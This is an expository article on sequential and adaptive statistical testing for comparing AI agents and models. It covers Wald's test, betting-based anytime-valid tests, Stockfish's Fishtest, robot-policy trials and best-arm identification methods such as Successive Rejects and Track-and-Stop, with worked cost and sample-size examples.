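The statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that A wins 50% of the discordant tasks or that it wins 60%. After each discordant task, the evaluator updates a running total, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results so far are under 60% than under 50%:

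- if A wins the task, she adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182
- if B wins it, she adds ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223

For 5% false positives and 80% power, she stops and declares A better when the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, or gives up on A when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. At the upper threshold, the results are 16 times as likely under 60% as under 50%. If the test ends there in 80% of evaluations when the 60% hypothesis is true, it can end there in only 80%/16 = 5% when the agents are equal.

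A's six wins and four losses give a total of 0.20, so she would have to continue.

To find the average length of the test, she divides the average final total by the average change per task. If A really wins 60%, the total ends at 2.77 in 80% of evaluations and at −1.56 in the other 20%, for an average of 1.91. Each discordant task adds 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201 on average, so the test takes about 95 discordant tasks. A fixed one-sided test with the same error rates takes about 153. (The last task usually carries the total slightly past the threshold, so the real average is a few tasks higher than 95.)

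If 20% of shared tasks are discordant, it takes about 475 tasks to get 95 discordant ones and about 765 to get 153. At $3.26 per run, testing both agents would cost about $3,100 instead of $5,000.

The test is even shorter when the answer is clear. It takes an average of about 66 discordant tasks if the agents are equal and 45 if A wins 70% of those tasks. It takes longest, about 110 on average, when A's true win rate is 56% or 57%. But if A's true win rate is 60%, nearly one test in five would still be running after 153 discordant tasks, so an evaluator with a fixed budget needs a rule for what to do if the budget runs out before the test ends.

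She also has to run the tasks in random order. If the benchmark lists its bugs by repository and she starts at the top, she may stop after seeing only the repositories that suit A.

### A few planned looks

Agent tasks can take hours, so evaluators usually run them in parallel batches and look at the results only after each batch. *Group-sequential* tests suit this way of working. The evaluator plans the number of looks and uses a threshold stricter than 5% at each, chosen so that the false positive rate across all looks is 5%. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces these designs to Pocock (1977) and to O'Brien and Fleming (1979). The table shows the p-value each design requires at five equally spaced looks.

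| Look | Ordinary test, repeated | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of any false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design stops sooner when the gap is large, but to keep 80% power it needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a fixed test would use. The O'Brien-Fleming design almost never stops at the first look, but its maximum is only about 3% larger. O'Brien-Fleming seems the better choice for most comparisons between agents, because small gaps are common and an evaluator who has to run every task will run only slightly more than a fixed test would need.

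### Testing by betting

A test is *anytime-valid* if it keeps its stated error rate no matter how often the experimenter checks the results or when she stops. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each discordant task, bets 20% of her money on A at even odds. A win multiplies her money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8.

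If the agents are equally good, no strategy can make a profit on average. If she plans to quit as soon as she has $20, her average final sum can't exceed the $1 she started with, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. This bound is *Ville's inequality*. If her money reaches $20, she can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even if she didn't plan the number of looks or a maximum sample size. A's six wins and four losses would leave her with $1.22, which is hardly any evidence.

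With a 20% stake, the gambler's money equals Wald's ratio for 60% against 50%, because a win for A multiplies both by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a loss multiplies both by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If A wins 60% of the discordant tasks, she reaches $20 after an average of about 149 of them. Wald's test is shorter partly because it stops without finding A better in one evaluation out of five, whereas the gambler keeps betting.

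The size of the stake affects power but not validity. If A wins 60% of tasks, her money grows fastest with a 20% stake. With a 60% stake, it would typically shrink by about 8% per task, even though A is better. Practical methods therefore adjust the stake as results arrive or spread the money over many stake sizes at once.

The same idea gives an error bar that she can check at any time. For every possible win rate, she imagines a separate gambler who bets at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. After each task, her interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true rate. Each is wider than an ordinary confidence interval computed once from the same tasks.

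Hait applies confidence sequences to the difference between two systems across several groups of tasks, such as repositories. To get one overall result, he recommends pooling the groups in the proportions the evaluator cares about. Combining separately valid intervals for each group instead makes the overall interval much wider. In his simplified case of J equally important groups, it is at least √J times as wide, which is more than three times as wide for ten groups.

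### Does looking early cost power?

The betting test can continue forever, but this is of little use on a benchmark with 500 tasks, and it reduces the test's power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares tests on 100 normally distributed observations whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero. The fixed test detects this difference 91% of the time. A betting test based on Wald's ratio detects it 79% of the time if it uses the true mean to set its stakes, and 47% if it must estimate the mean as it goes.

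They show that an anytime-valid test with a fixed maximum number of observations can match the fixed test's power. After each observation, the anytime-valid test calculates the probability that the fixed test will reject the null hypothesis at the end, given the results so far and assuming the null holds for the remaining data. This probability starts at the fixed test's false positive rate and ends at 1 if the fixed test rejects the null and 0 if it doesn't, so the two tests reach the same final decision.

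Suppose the evaluator plans an exact one-sided test on 153 discordant tasks, which requires A to win at least 88. After 100 of these tasks, A has won 62. An ordinary one-sided test at that point would give a p-value of 0.01. But A still needs to win at least 26 of the remaining 53, which would happen about 61% of the time if the two agents were equally good, so the value of the sequential test is 0.61.

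That brings her closer to a rejection but isn't one yet. If she has to stop there, Koning and van Meer prove that she can run a follow-up test on new data at significance level 0.61 and still keep the false positive rate of the whole procedure to at most 5%. She can reject before the end only when the remaining tasks can no longer change the decision. For an agent that wins 60% of the time, that usually happens at its 88th win, only a few tasks before the end. The method is therefore "free" only if she fixes the maximum sample and the final test in advance, and the guarantee of equal power applies at that maximum, not to a final decision at an earlier look.

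Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, accept a small tradeoff to stop earlier. They reject as soon as the predicted probability that the final test will reject crosses a threshold below 1. A simple version runs the final test at a 4.75% level and stops once that probability reaches 95%. A 1982 result by Lan and colleagues implies that the false positive rate is then at most 4.75/0.95 = 5%. Holmes and Walker set the threshold by simulation instead, because this bound is stricter than necessary.

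In their examples, stopping early reduced the sample by about 20% to 25% on average when the null hypothesis was false. It also lowered power by about half a percentage point, which a 2% larger maximum sample restored. In one example, the fixed test had 90% power, their test had 91% with the larger maximum, and a betting test had 44%. Only the betting test could have continued past the maximum, but an evaluator who has no more tasks can't use that advantage.

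### Chess engines on Fishtest

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish test proposed changes by having the new version play the old one. Their testing system, Fishtest, uses a generalized form of Wald's test that estimates unknown quantities, such as how much results vary, from the games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system analyses games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. In the second game of each pair, the versions swap sides and replay the same opening, so an opening that favours White helps each of them once. Treating the pair as one outcome also accounts for the dependence between its games, and it saves many games compared with scoring each game separately as a win, draw or loss.

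The stopping thresholds are ±2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), for a 5% error rate in each direction. The two hypotheses, or bounds, are gains in *normalized Elo*, a chess rating scale adjusted for how much results vary. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish tests an improvement with bounds of 0 and 2 in fast games, then 0.5 and 2.5 in slower ones. For a code simplification, which only has to avoid making the engine noticeably weaker, the bounds are −1.75 and 0.25. Most engines outside the top 200 use 0 and 10, which require about a twenty-fifth as many games as 0 and 2.

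The table shows the number of games for each of five changes, from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) and later entries in the same series (*20251228-1355*, *20260218-0454*, *20260504-0631* and *20260810-1309*).

| Date of change | Purpose | Games in first test | Games in second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | Improvement | 134,144 (passed) | 75,360 (failed) |
| 28 December 2025 | Improvement | 141,120 (passed) | 66,576 (passed) |
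| 18 February 2026 | Improvement | 21,424 (passed) | 33,410 (passed) |
| 4 May 2026 | Simplification | 364,768 (passed) | 146,382 (passed) |
| 10 August 2026 | Simplification | 203,424 (passed) | 253,488 (passed) |

In the first test of the December change, the new version scored 50.17%. Fast chess games can be played in large enough numbers to detect an advantage that small, whereas two agents whose results differ on 12% of 500 software tasks must be more than 4 points apart for a reliable comparison. The May simplification passed its first test even though the new version lost 135 more games than it won, because a deficit that small over 364,768 games is much more likely if the true difference is +0.25 than if it is −1.75.

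The second test uses new games, so luck in the first doesn't carry over. A change that adds no strength has roughly a 5% chance of passing each test, so it passes both at most about once in 400 attempts. The November change passed the first test and failed the second, which could mean that its first result was lucky or that it helps only in fast games.

### Robot policies with 50 trials

People who test physical robots can usually run only a few trials, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say that 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical. They propose STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies whose trials end in success or failure.

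The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials. STEP then computes in advance whether to stop for every possible pair of success counts at every stage. It spreads the allowed 5% of false positives evenly over the trials and makes the stopping regions as large as that allowance permits. Unlike Wald's test, STEP doesn't require a specific hypothesis about each policy's success rate. The table gives results from real robots, tested at the 5% level, and from simulations, tested at the 1% level.

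| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
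| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Sequential tests can end easy comparisons early, but none in the study could decide the carrot comparison, where the observed rates differed by 8 points, within 100 trials. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if these were the true rates, a confident decision would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy.

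When the gap is large, setting a high maximum number of trials delays the decision only slightly. On the towel task, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 moved the decision from 19 trials to 23. This makes a sequential test attractive when the evaluator doesn't know how large the gap will be.

Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 for a betting test and 578 for an older method based on a normal approximation. In simulations capped at 500 trials with a true gap of 10 points, the betting test also had noticeably lower power, as Koning and van Meer's results suggest.

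### Model updates with a few human labels

Grading answers sometimes costs more than running the models. A developer who updates a language model can cheaply have another model judge every answer, but the judge makes mistakes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines the judge's grades with human labels collected one at a time. Its method, SOLD, decides whether an update improved accuracy by more than a tolerance, worsened it by more than the tolerance, or did neither.

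Each prompt's outcome is the new version's result minus the old version's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The judge predicts the outcome of every prompt, and SOLD starts from the average prediction. Each time a human labels a prompt, SOLD subtracts the judge's prediction from the label, divides the difference by how likely it was to choose that prompt compared with random sampling, and adds the result to the average prediction. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is badly wrong. SOLD places simulated bets on the corrected estimates and stops when its balance reaches a threshold.

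SOLD labels each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Neyman allocation instead labels mainly the prompts the judge is unsure about, which can backfire in a betting test because the prompts it rarely labels can produce large corrections. Suppose the judge predicts 0.9 for a prompt and the human label is −1. The correction is −1.9 if SOLD labels such prompts at the ordinary rate, but −7.6 if it labels them a quarter as often. No bet may lose more than the gambler has, so she must keep every stake small if a correction that large is possible.

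In eight replayed comparisons of language models on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, random labelling using the judge's predictions needed 1.36 times as many labels as SOLD on average. Random labelling without the judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD, and Neyman allocation with the judge needed 9.5 times as many. SOLD needed fewer labels than random labelling without the judge mostly because of the judge's predictions, and to a lesser extent because of its choice of prompts. SOLD made no wrong decisions in these replays.

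The savings shrink when the change is close to the tolerance. In four tests on a set of factual questions, the true improvement exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, and labelling every prompt on which the versions' answers differed would have taken just 1.9 times as many labels as SOLD. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that distinguishing models with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark. They add that testing in stages can take longer than running everything at once.

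SOLD's guarantee covers the average over its fixed set of prompts, not performance on new ones.

### The score at an early stop

Wald's test stops once A's lead is large enough, which happens sooner if A has a lucky run. If the test ends in A's favour after 40 discordant tasks, A must have won 29 of them, or 72.5%. If it ends after about 150, A has won about 60%. The short tests therefore exaggerate A's advantage when its true win rate on discordant tasks is 60%. If 20% of all tasks are discordant, 29 wins out of 40 give an estimated lead of 9 percentage points, when the true lead is 4.

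Stopping early can exaggerate the gap between agents, much as significant gaps are exaggerated in small fixed samples. The exaggeration is larger in the tests that stop soonest. An ordinary 95% interval computed at the stopping point is also unreliable, because it assumes that the sample size doesn't depend on the results. A confidence sequence remains valid, although the estimate at its centre can still be too high.

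Fishtest estimates the gain from a finished test with a formula that accounts for the stopping rule. Next Chess Move doesn't need this correction because it plays each development version 20,000 times against an older Stockfish, whatever the early results. An evaluator of agents could stop the comparison early and then measure the gap on a smaller, fixed number of new tasks. If she only needs to choose between A and B, she can skip the second measurement, because overestimating the gap does not change the decision's error rate.

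### Sequential tests of many pairs

A sequential test controls false positives from repeated looks at one pair of agents, but not from testing all 45 pairs among ten agents. With a Bonferroni correction, each gambler must reach 45 × $20 = $900 instead of $20. If one agent wins 60% of discordant tasks, a gambler betting on it needs about 338 of those tasks to reach $900, compared with 149 to reach $20.

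The *e-Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure, which Zhou, Xie and Liu recommend when a developer tests many updates, controls the false discovery rate instead. With 45 pairs, the evaluator finds the largest k for which k gamblers each have at least $900/k, and declares those k differences real. For example, if nine gamblers have at least $100 each, all nine differences count. The guarantee holds even if pairs stop at different times, and however they depend on one another, which matters here because each agent appears in nine pairs. When updates arrive one after another, a related method called e-LOND lets the developer decide on each one without waiting for later ones.

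A claim that a policy is better on every task needs no correction for multiple tests. Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that one policy was better on all three simulated tasks, so they tested each at the 1% level and reported a combined level of 3%. But if the policy is not better on one of the tasks, they would conclude that it is better on all three only if the test on that task gives a false positive, which happens at most 1% of the time. Hait cites this classical argument for claims that must hold across several mixes of tasks. Snyder and colleagues could have tested each task at 3% for the same combined level, and probably stopped sooner.

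Settling one comparison early may not save any runs. Suppose that after 60 tasks agent A is clearly better than the tenth agent but still can't be distinguished from agent B. The evaluator has to keep running A to compare it with B, and she can drop the tenth agent only when none of its other comparisons matters any more. If she wants a complete ranking, she has to keep running the two closest agents until she can tell them apart or reaches her maximum number of tasks. If they are equally good, she will probably reach the maximum without a decision.

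## The theory of dividing a test budget among many agents

A buyer who wants only the best of ten agents can stop testing any agent that is clearly worse than another and spend the runs on those that might still be the best. Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*. (An "arm" is one of the options, after the lever of a slot machine, or one-armed bandit.)

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, distinguish two forms of the problem. In the *fixed-confidence* form, the evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%, and tests until she can name the best agent with at most that risk. In the *fixed-budget* form, she has a set number of test outcomes and tries to make the risk of naming the wrong agent as small as possible.

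An early treatment, *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954), gives every option the same number of observations, chosen so that the ranking is correct with a desired probability if the true differences are at least a stated size. Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% chance of picking the best of ten agents whenever it truly leads by 5 points or more. If the scores are independent, 5 points must equal 3.42 standard errors of an agent's score, the same multiple as in multiple comparisons with the best. At pass rates near 70%, that takes about 980 tasks per agent, or 9,800 runs in total. The worst agent gets as many runs as the best, even if its early results are poor.

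### Races

Maron and Moore (1994), in *Hoeffding Races*, let the results determine how much testing each option gets. They were choosing among prediction models, but an evaluator can race agents in the same way:

1. Pick a task at random and run every remaining agent on it.
2. Update each agent's score and the interval around it.
3. Drop any agent whose interval lies entirely below another agent's.
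4. Repeat until only one agent is left or the tasks run out.

With m agents, N tasks and an overall error rate α, each interval extends this far either side of the score after n tasks:

√(ln(2mN/α) / (2n))

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. The factor mN is a Bonferroni correction for checking every agent after every task.

Suppose five agents have true pass rates of 70%, 68%, 65%, 60% and 50%. They race over 5,000 tasks with α at 5%, and their scores stay close to their true rates. The evaluator drops the 50% agent after about 690 tasks and the 60% agent after about 2,760, but the other three run all 5,000. She uses about 18,500 runs instead of 25,000, but still doesn't know which of those three is best.

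Maron and Moore call their bound "extremely pessimistic". A later racing method, *successive elimination*, uses anytime-valid intervals instead. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* credits the method to Even-Dar and colleagues (2006).

How much testing a race saves depends on how many models it can eliminate. Maron and Moore raced 95 models on each of several problems. On a robot-control problem, the race eliminated all but six models and used 83% fewer tests than testing every model on every point. On a problem about pool shots, 75 models remained and the race saved only 10%.

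### The sum of 1/gap²

The number of outcomes needed to separate two agents grows with 1/gap², so the sum of 1/gap² over all the best agent's rivals measures how hard the best agent is to find.

| Agent's true pass rate | Gap to the best | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2 points | 2,500 |
| 65% | 5 points | 400 |
| 60% | 10 points | 100 |
| 50% | 20 points | 25 |
| Sum | | 3,025 |

The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the sum. The closest rival contributes 83% of the sum, and removing the 50% agent before testing would reduce it by less than 1%.

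Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, also count the best agent, which needs as many outcomes as its closest rival, bringing the sum to 5,525. Testing all five agents equally would take 12,500 units, because each agent would need the 2,500 that the closest pair requires. An ideal adaptive method would therefore need a little less than half as many outcomes as equal testing.

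The saving is much larger when most agents are clearly worse. Suppose that, of 30 agents, one is 2 points behind the best and the other 28 are 20 points behind. Equal testing takes 75,000 units, while the sum is 5,700. But if all 29 rivals are 2 points behind, the sum is also 75,000 and adaptive testing saves nothing.

Real evaluations vary just as widely. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, calculated the sum over rivals for several complete tables of results. The sum was 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, and rose to 4,462 when the clear winner, GPT-4 Turbo, was excluded. For 205 ways of prompting one model to solve 784 maths problems, it was 107,445, because many of the prompts worked about equally well.

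### Successive Rejects and sequential halving

The evaluator doesn't know the gaps before testing, so she can't use them to plan. *Successive Rejects*, the fixed-budget method that Audibert and colleagues proposed, doesn't need them. It tests all remaining agents equally, drops the one with the lowest score, and repeats until one is left. With K agents and a budget of T outcomes, the number of outcomes per remaining agent when s agents are left is

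(T − K) / (L × s), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For five agents, L is 1.783. With 1,000 outcomes, the evaluator drops one agent when each agent has 112 outcomes, another when each remaining agent has 140, and a third at 186, then chooses between the last two at 279. Equal division would give every agent 200.

She is very unlikely to drop the best agent in the first round, because it would have to score below even the 50% agent on 112 outcomes, which happens in about one evaluation in 1,000. The last comparison is the hard one, and 79 extra outcomes per agent help only a little there.

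*Sequential halving*, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh published in 2013, drops about half the remaining agents in each round and divides the budget about equally among the rounds. Five agents take three rounds, with 66, 111 and 166 new outcomes per remaining agent. For 100 agents it takes seven rounds, compared with 99 for Successive Rejects, and having fewer rounds is convenient when an evaluator runs agents in parallel. But the original version ranks agents only on the current round's results, which would leave the two finalists with 166 outcomes each, fewer than under equal division. If the evaluator keeps the earlier results, each finalist has 343 outcomes.

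Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, found that the original schedule for Successive Rejects allocates too much of the test budget to the early rounds. When many agents remain, the best one is dropped only if it scores below all the others, which is much less likely than scoring below a single rival. Their schedule therefore makes the count per agent proportional to 2s/(s − 1)² instead of 1/s. The table compares the methods on 1,000 outcomes. The last column is the chance that the 70% agent outscores the 68% agent if both reach the final.

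| Method | Outcomes per agent at each elimination | Chance of the right order in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 200 for all | 67% |
| Successive Rejects | 112, 140, 186, 279 | 70% |
| Sequential halving, keeping all results | 66 (two agents), 177, 343 | 71% |
| Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 57, 81, 136, 362 | 72% |

Under any schedule, 1,000 outcomes are too few for these five agents. The top two need about 2,900 outcomes each for the final to have only a 5% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. The total would be about 14,500 outcomes under equal division, 10,300 with Successive Rejects and 8,000 with the new schedule.

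For normally distributed outcomes, Khair and Komiyama compared each method's worst case, relative to the sum of 1/gap², with the best that any adaptive method could achieve. With many agents, the original schedule can need about four times the best method's budget to reach the same very low error rate. Their method never needs more than 12/11 times the best method's budget.

But that guarantee is for large budgets, and dropping agents after so few outcomes can cause more errors. The new schedule made significantly fewer errors in nine of 12 simulated problems, and the original made significantly fewer in one. In that one, the new schedule dropped the first of 40 options after 27 outcomes each, while the original waited for 53. The new schedule chose wrongly in 15.9% of trials, compared with 5.0% for the original. Agent evaluations usually have small budgets, so the original schedule seems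 a reasonable choice when a few unlucky results could eliminate a good agent.

With only two agents, Successive Rejects divides the budget equally, which Audibert and colleagues note is optimal. An evaluator choosing between two agents can therefore save runs by stopping early, but not by testing one agent more than the other.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann studied the fixed-confidence form. They first derived a lower bound on the average number of outcomes that any method with the same guarantee needs.

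To name the 70% agent as best, the evaluator has to rule out every other explanation of her results in which a different agent is best. The hardest to rule out is that the top two agents both pass about 69% of tasks, with the second slightly ahead. For roughly normal outcomes with variance V, the evidence that an average outcome gives against rival a is

(w₁ × wₐ / (w₁ + wₐ)) × gapₐ² / (2V)

where w₁ and wₐ are the shares of all outcomes that go to the best agent and to the rival. Her conclusion is only as secure as the evidence against the strongest remaining rival, so the best division makes this quantity equal for all rivals. For an error rate δ, the average number of outcomes is then at least

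(1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (evidence per outcome)

At a 5% error rate, the numerator of this fraction is 2.65, and the bound for the five agents is about 12,000 outcomes. The ideal division gives about 5,700 outcomes to each of the top two agents, 490 to the third, 120 to the fourth and 30 to the fifth.

*Track-and-Stop* approximates this division without knowing the true pass rates. After each outcome, it calculates the ideal division as if the current scores were the true rates, then runs the agent that is furthest behind its share. It also runs any agent that has had very little testing, because an agent with an unlucky start might otherwise not be run enough to correct its score. It stops when the results are sufficiently more likely if the current leader is the best agent than if any other agent is. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the average number of outcomes approaches the lower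 bound as the allowed error rate approaches zero. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the average may be noticeably higher than the bound.

The fixed-confidence method needs 12,000 outcomes, more than the 10,300 that Successive Rejects needs for about the same risk, because it has to keep its error rate at 5% whatever the gaps are. The evaluator could choose a budget of 10,300 only if she already knew the gaps.

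The fixed-budget form has no equivalent of Track-and-Stop. Khair and Komiyama cite several proofs that no fixed-budget method is best on every set of agents. According to *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), a method that doesn't know a problem's difficulty in advance sometimes needs more outcomes than one that does, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

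### Finding an agent close to the best

If two agents tie for best, the gap is zero and 1/gap² is infinite, so a method that must identify a single best agent may never stop. The standard theory of Track-and-Stop assumes no ties. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) extends the method to accept any of several equally good agents, but near-ties are more common than exact ones and still require very many samples.

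A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for any agent within a stated margin of the best. Every gap smaller than the margin then counts in the sum as if it were equal to the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the closest rival contributes 400 instead of 2,500, and the sum falls from 3,025 to 925. In the race, the evaluator can apply a simple version of this rule by stopping once the intervals are narrow enough and accepting any remaining agent.

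In the five-agent example, finding an agent within 5 points of the best is much easier than finding the best one. With 200 outcomes per agent, the evaluator picks the best agent at most two-thirds of the time. But she picks one within 5 points of the best at least 98% of the time, because the 60% agent rarely outscores the 70% agent and the 50% agent almost never does. The second probability is usually more relevant to someone choosing an agent to use, and achieving it doesn't require an adaptive method.

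Bechhofer also used a margin, but his guarantee covers the choice of the single best agent and applies only if that agent leads by at least the margin.

### Shared tasks

Most of this theory assumes that agents' outcomes are independent, so it doesn't use paired comparisons. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) adds paired comparisons to Successive Rejects by running all the remaining models on the same questions. The method's guarantee improves as the models' results become more alike.

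Testing agents on the same tasks can matter more than how the budget is divided among them. If the top two agents' results have a correlation of 0.54, as A's and B's do, equal division on 200 shared tasks ranks the two correctly 74% of the time. Successive Rejects ranks them correctly 70% of the time with separate tasks and 77% of the time with shared tasks.

Adaptive testing compares the finalists more precisely only if the evaluator has enough tasks. Successive Rejects needs 279 tasks to do this, which may be more than the benchmark has. If the benchmark has 200 tasks, 1,000 runs are enough to test all five agents on every task. Dropping agents early would still save money, but the evaluator could use the saved runs on the finalists only by repeating tasks, which would not reduce task noise.

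### Unequal costs

The most expensive agent on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs about 100 times as much to run as the cheapest. If an evaluator compares two such agents on separate tasks and their outcomes have the same variance, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each agent in proportion to 1/√cost. The cheap agent then gets ten times as many runs as the expensive one, and the comparison costs 40% less than it would with equal numbers of runs.

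If the correlation between two agents' scores is 0.54, running both equally often on the same tasks costs 54% less than running them equally often on separate tasks, for the same precision. Evaluators should therefore be careful about saving money in ways that break up these pairs of runs on the same task.

With many agents, the evaluator also has to decide which are worth the expense of testing. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* gives each agent a priority score, which is high if the agent has done well so far, its performance is still uncertain, and it is cheap to test.

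### Pairwise votes

Some evaluations collect votes between two agents instead of a score for each. The evaluator then has to choose which of the many possible pairs to compare. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, has 16 candidates and therefore 120 pairs. A model such as Bradley-Terry makes this choice easier because a vote between two agents also gives information about how each would do against the rest.

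In *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) don't assume such a model. They look for a *Condorcet winner*, an agent that would win more than half the votes against every other agent. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because voters could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the researchers checked that their data had one.

To rule out an agent as the Condorcet winner, the evaluator needs only to show that it loses to one opponent, not necessarily the best. Suppose a weak agent wins 25% of votes against the best agent and 30% against a middling one. The best agent costs $19 per answer and the other two cost $1 each. Each comparison with the best agent gives about 1.6 times as much evidence that the weak agent loses, but it costs $20 instead of $2. Comparisons with the middling agent therefore give about six times as much evidence per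 dollar. Gharat and colleagues use this calculation in a version of Track-and-Stop that favours cheap, informative pairs.

### What adaptive testing gives up

Adaptive testing makes the error bars uneven. With Successive Rejects and 1,000 outcomes, the standard error is 2.7 points for the 70% agent if it lasts to the final round, and 4.7 points for the 50% agent if it is eliminated first. Under equal division, both would be close to 3.3 points. The ideal fixed-confidence division is much more uneven. With 12,000 outcomes, the standard error is 0.6 points for the best agent and 9.3 points for the worst.

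The scores also become biased. If an agent has an unlucky start, the evaluator stops testing it, so later results never correct its low score. An agent with a lucky start gets more testing, which usually brings its score back down. Suppose an agent with a true pass rate of 70% attempts 50 tasks, and the evaluator drops it if it scores below 70% and otherwise gives it 50 more. On average, its final score is about 6 points too low if she drops the agent and about 2 points too high if she keeps it. Across all such evaluations, the final score averages 1.3 points too low.

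As with a comparison that stops early, the remedy is either an anytime-valid interval or a fresh test of the winner on new tasks.

Adaptive testing doesn't reliably rank the agents below the best one. With 12,000 outcomes, the ideal division for finding the best agent puts the 65% and 60% agents in the right order only about 84% of the time. Equal division would do so more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator reporting an adaptive test should therefore say which agents she dropped and after how many tasks, instead of ranking them.

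A public leaderboard has to give every agent a usable position, so it can't completely stop testing the weaker ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) simulates a compromise for voting platforms, in which most comparisons involve models near the top but every pair of models still gets some.

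## Adaptive budgets tried on recorded results

To test an adaptive algorithm, a researcher has to know which model is best and repeat the test many times. Running the models again for every repeat would be very expensive, so researchers usually *replay* old runs. They take a complete table, with a row for each model, a column for each question and a recorded score in every cell, and hide the scores. The algorithm picks a cell, a program reveals its score, and the algorithm uses that score to pick the next cell. When the budget runs out, the algorithm picks a winner, and the researcher checks whether that model has the highest average in the full table. Repeating this with different random choices shows how often the algorithm picks the best model at each budget.

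### Dropping weak models early

In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues replayed six tables 50 times each. Their first method, UCB-E, gives each model an optimistic score:

observed score + √(a / number of questions answered)

The method runs the model with the highest optimistic score on a random question it hasn't answered yet. With a = 1, the paper's setting, a model that passes 60% of 25 questions gets an optimistic score of 0.80, and one that passes 64% of 100 questions gets 0.74. The first model runs next because its pass rate is less certain. A model with a true pass rate of 50% falls to an optimistic score of about 0.70 after 25 questions, so it will rarely run again if the leader passes 70%.

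| Table | Models or prompts | Questions | Sum of 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 154 | 805 | 966 |
| AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 | 805 | 4,462 |
| PIQA (physical common sense), models | 103 | 1,000 | 10,273 |
| GSM8K (school maths), models | 122 | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| PIQA, prompts for one model | 177 | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| GSM8K, prompts for one model | 205 | 784 | 107,445 |

On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, UCB-E picked correctly in every repeat after revealing 8% of the cells, or about 64 questions per model on average. Three methods that chose cells at random needed 80% to 90%. One of these ran every model on the same questions, so the large saving came from running weak models on fewer questions. The sum of 1/gap² predicted a table's difficulty well. The share of cells needed to pick correctly in every repeat rose from just under 5% on the easiest table to more than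 20% on the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues counted a pick as "correct" if it was the highest-scoring model. Depending on the version of the measure, they also accepted any model within 0.1 or 1 point of the winner, or any that McNemar's test could not distinguish from it. Under that test, two models that disagree on 12% of 1,000 questions can differ by almost 3 points without the difference being significant at the 1% level. These looser criteria are sensible for a buyer, but they make high success rates easier to reach.

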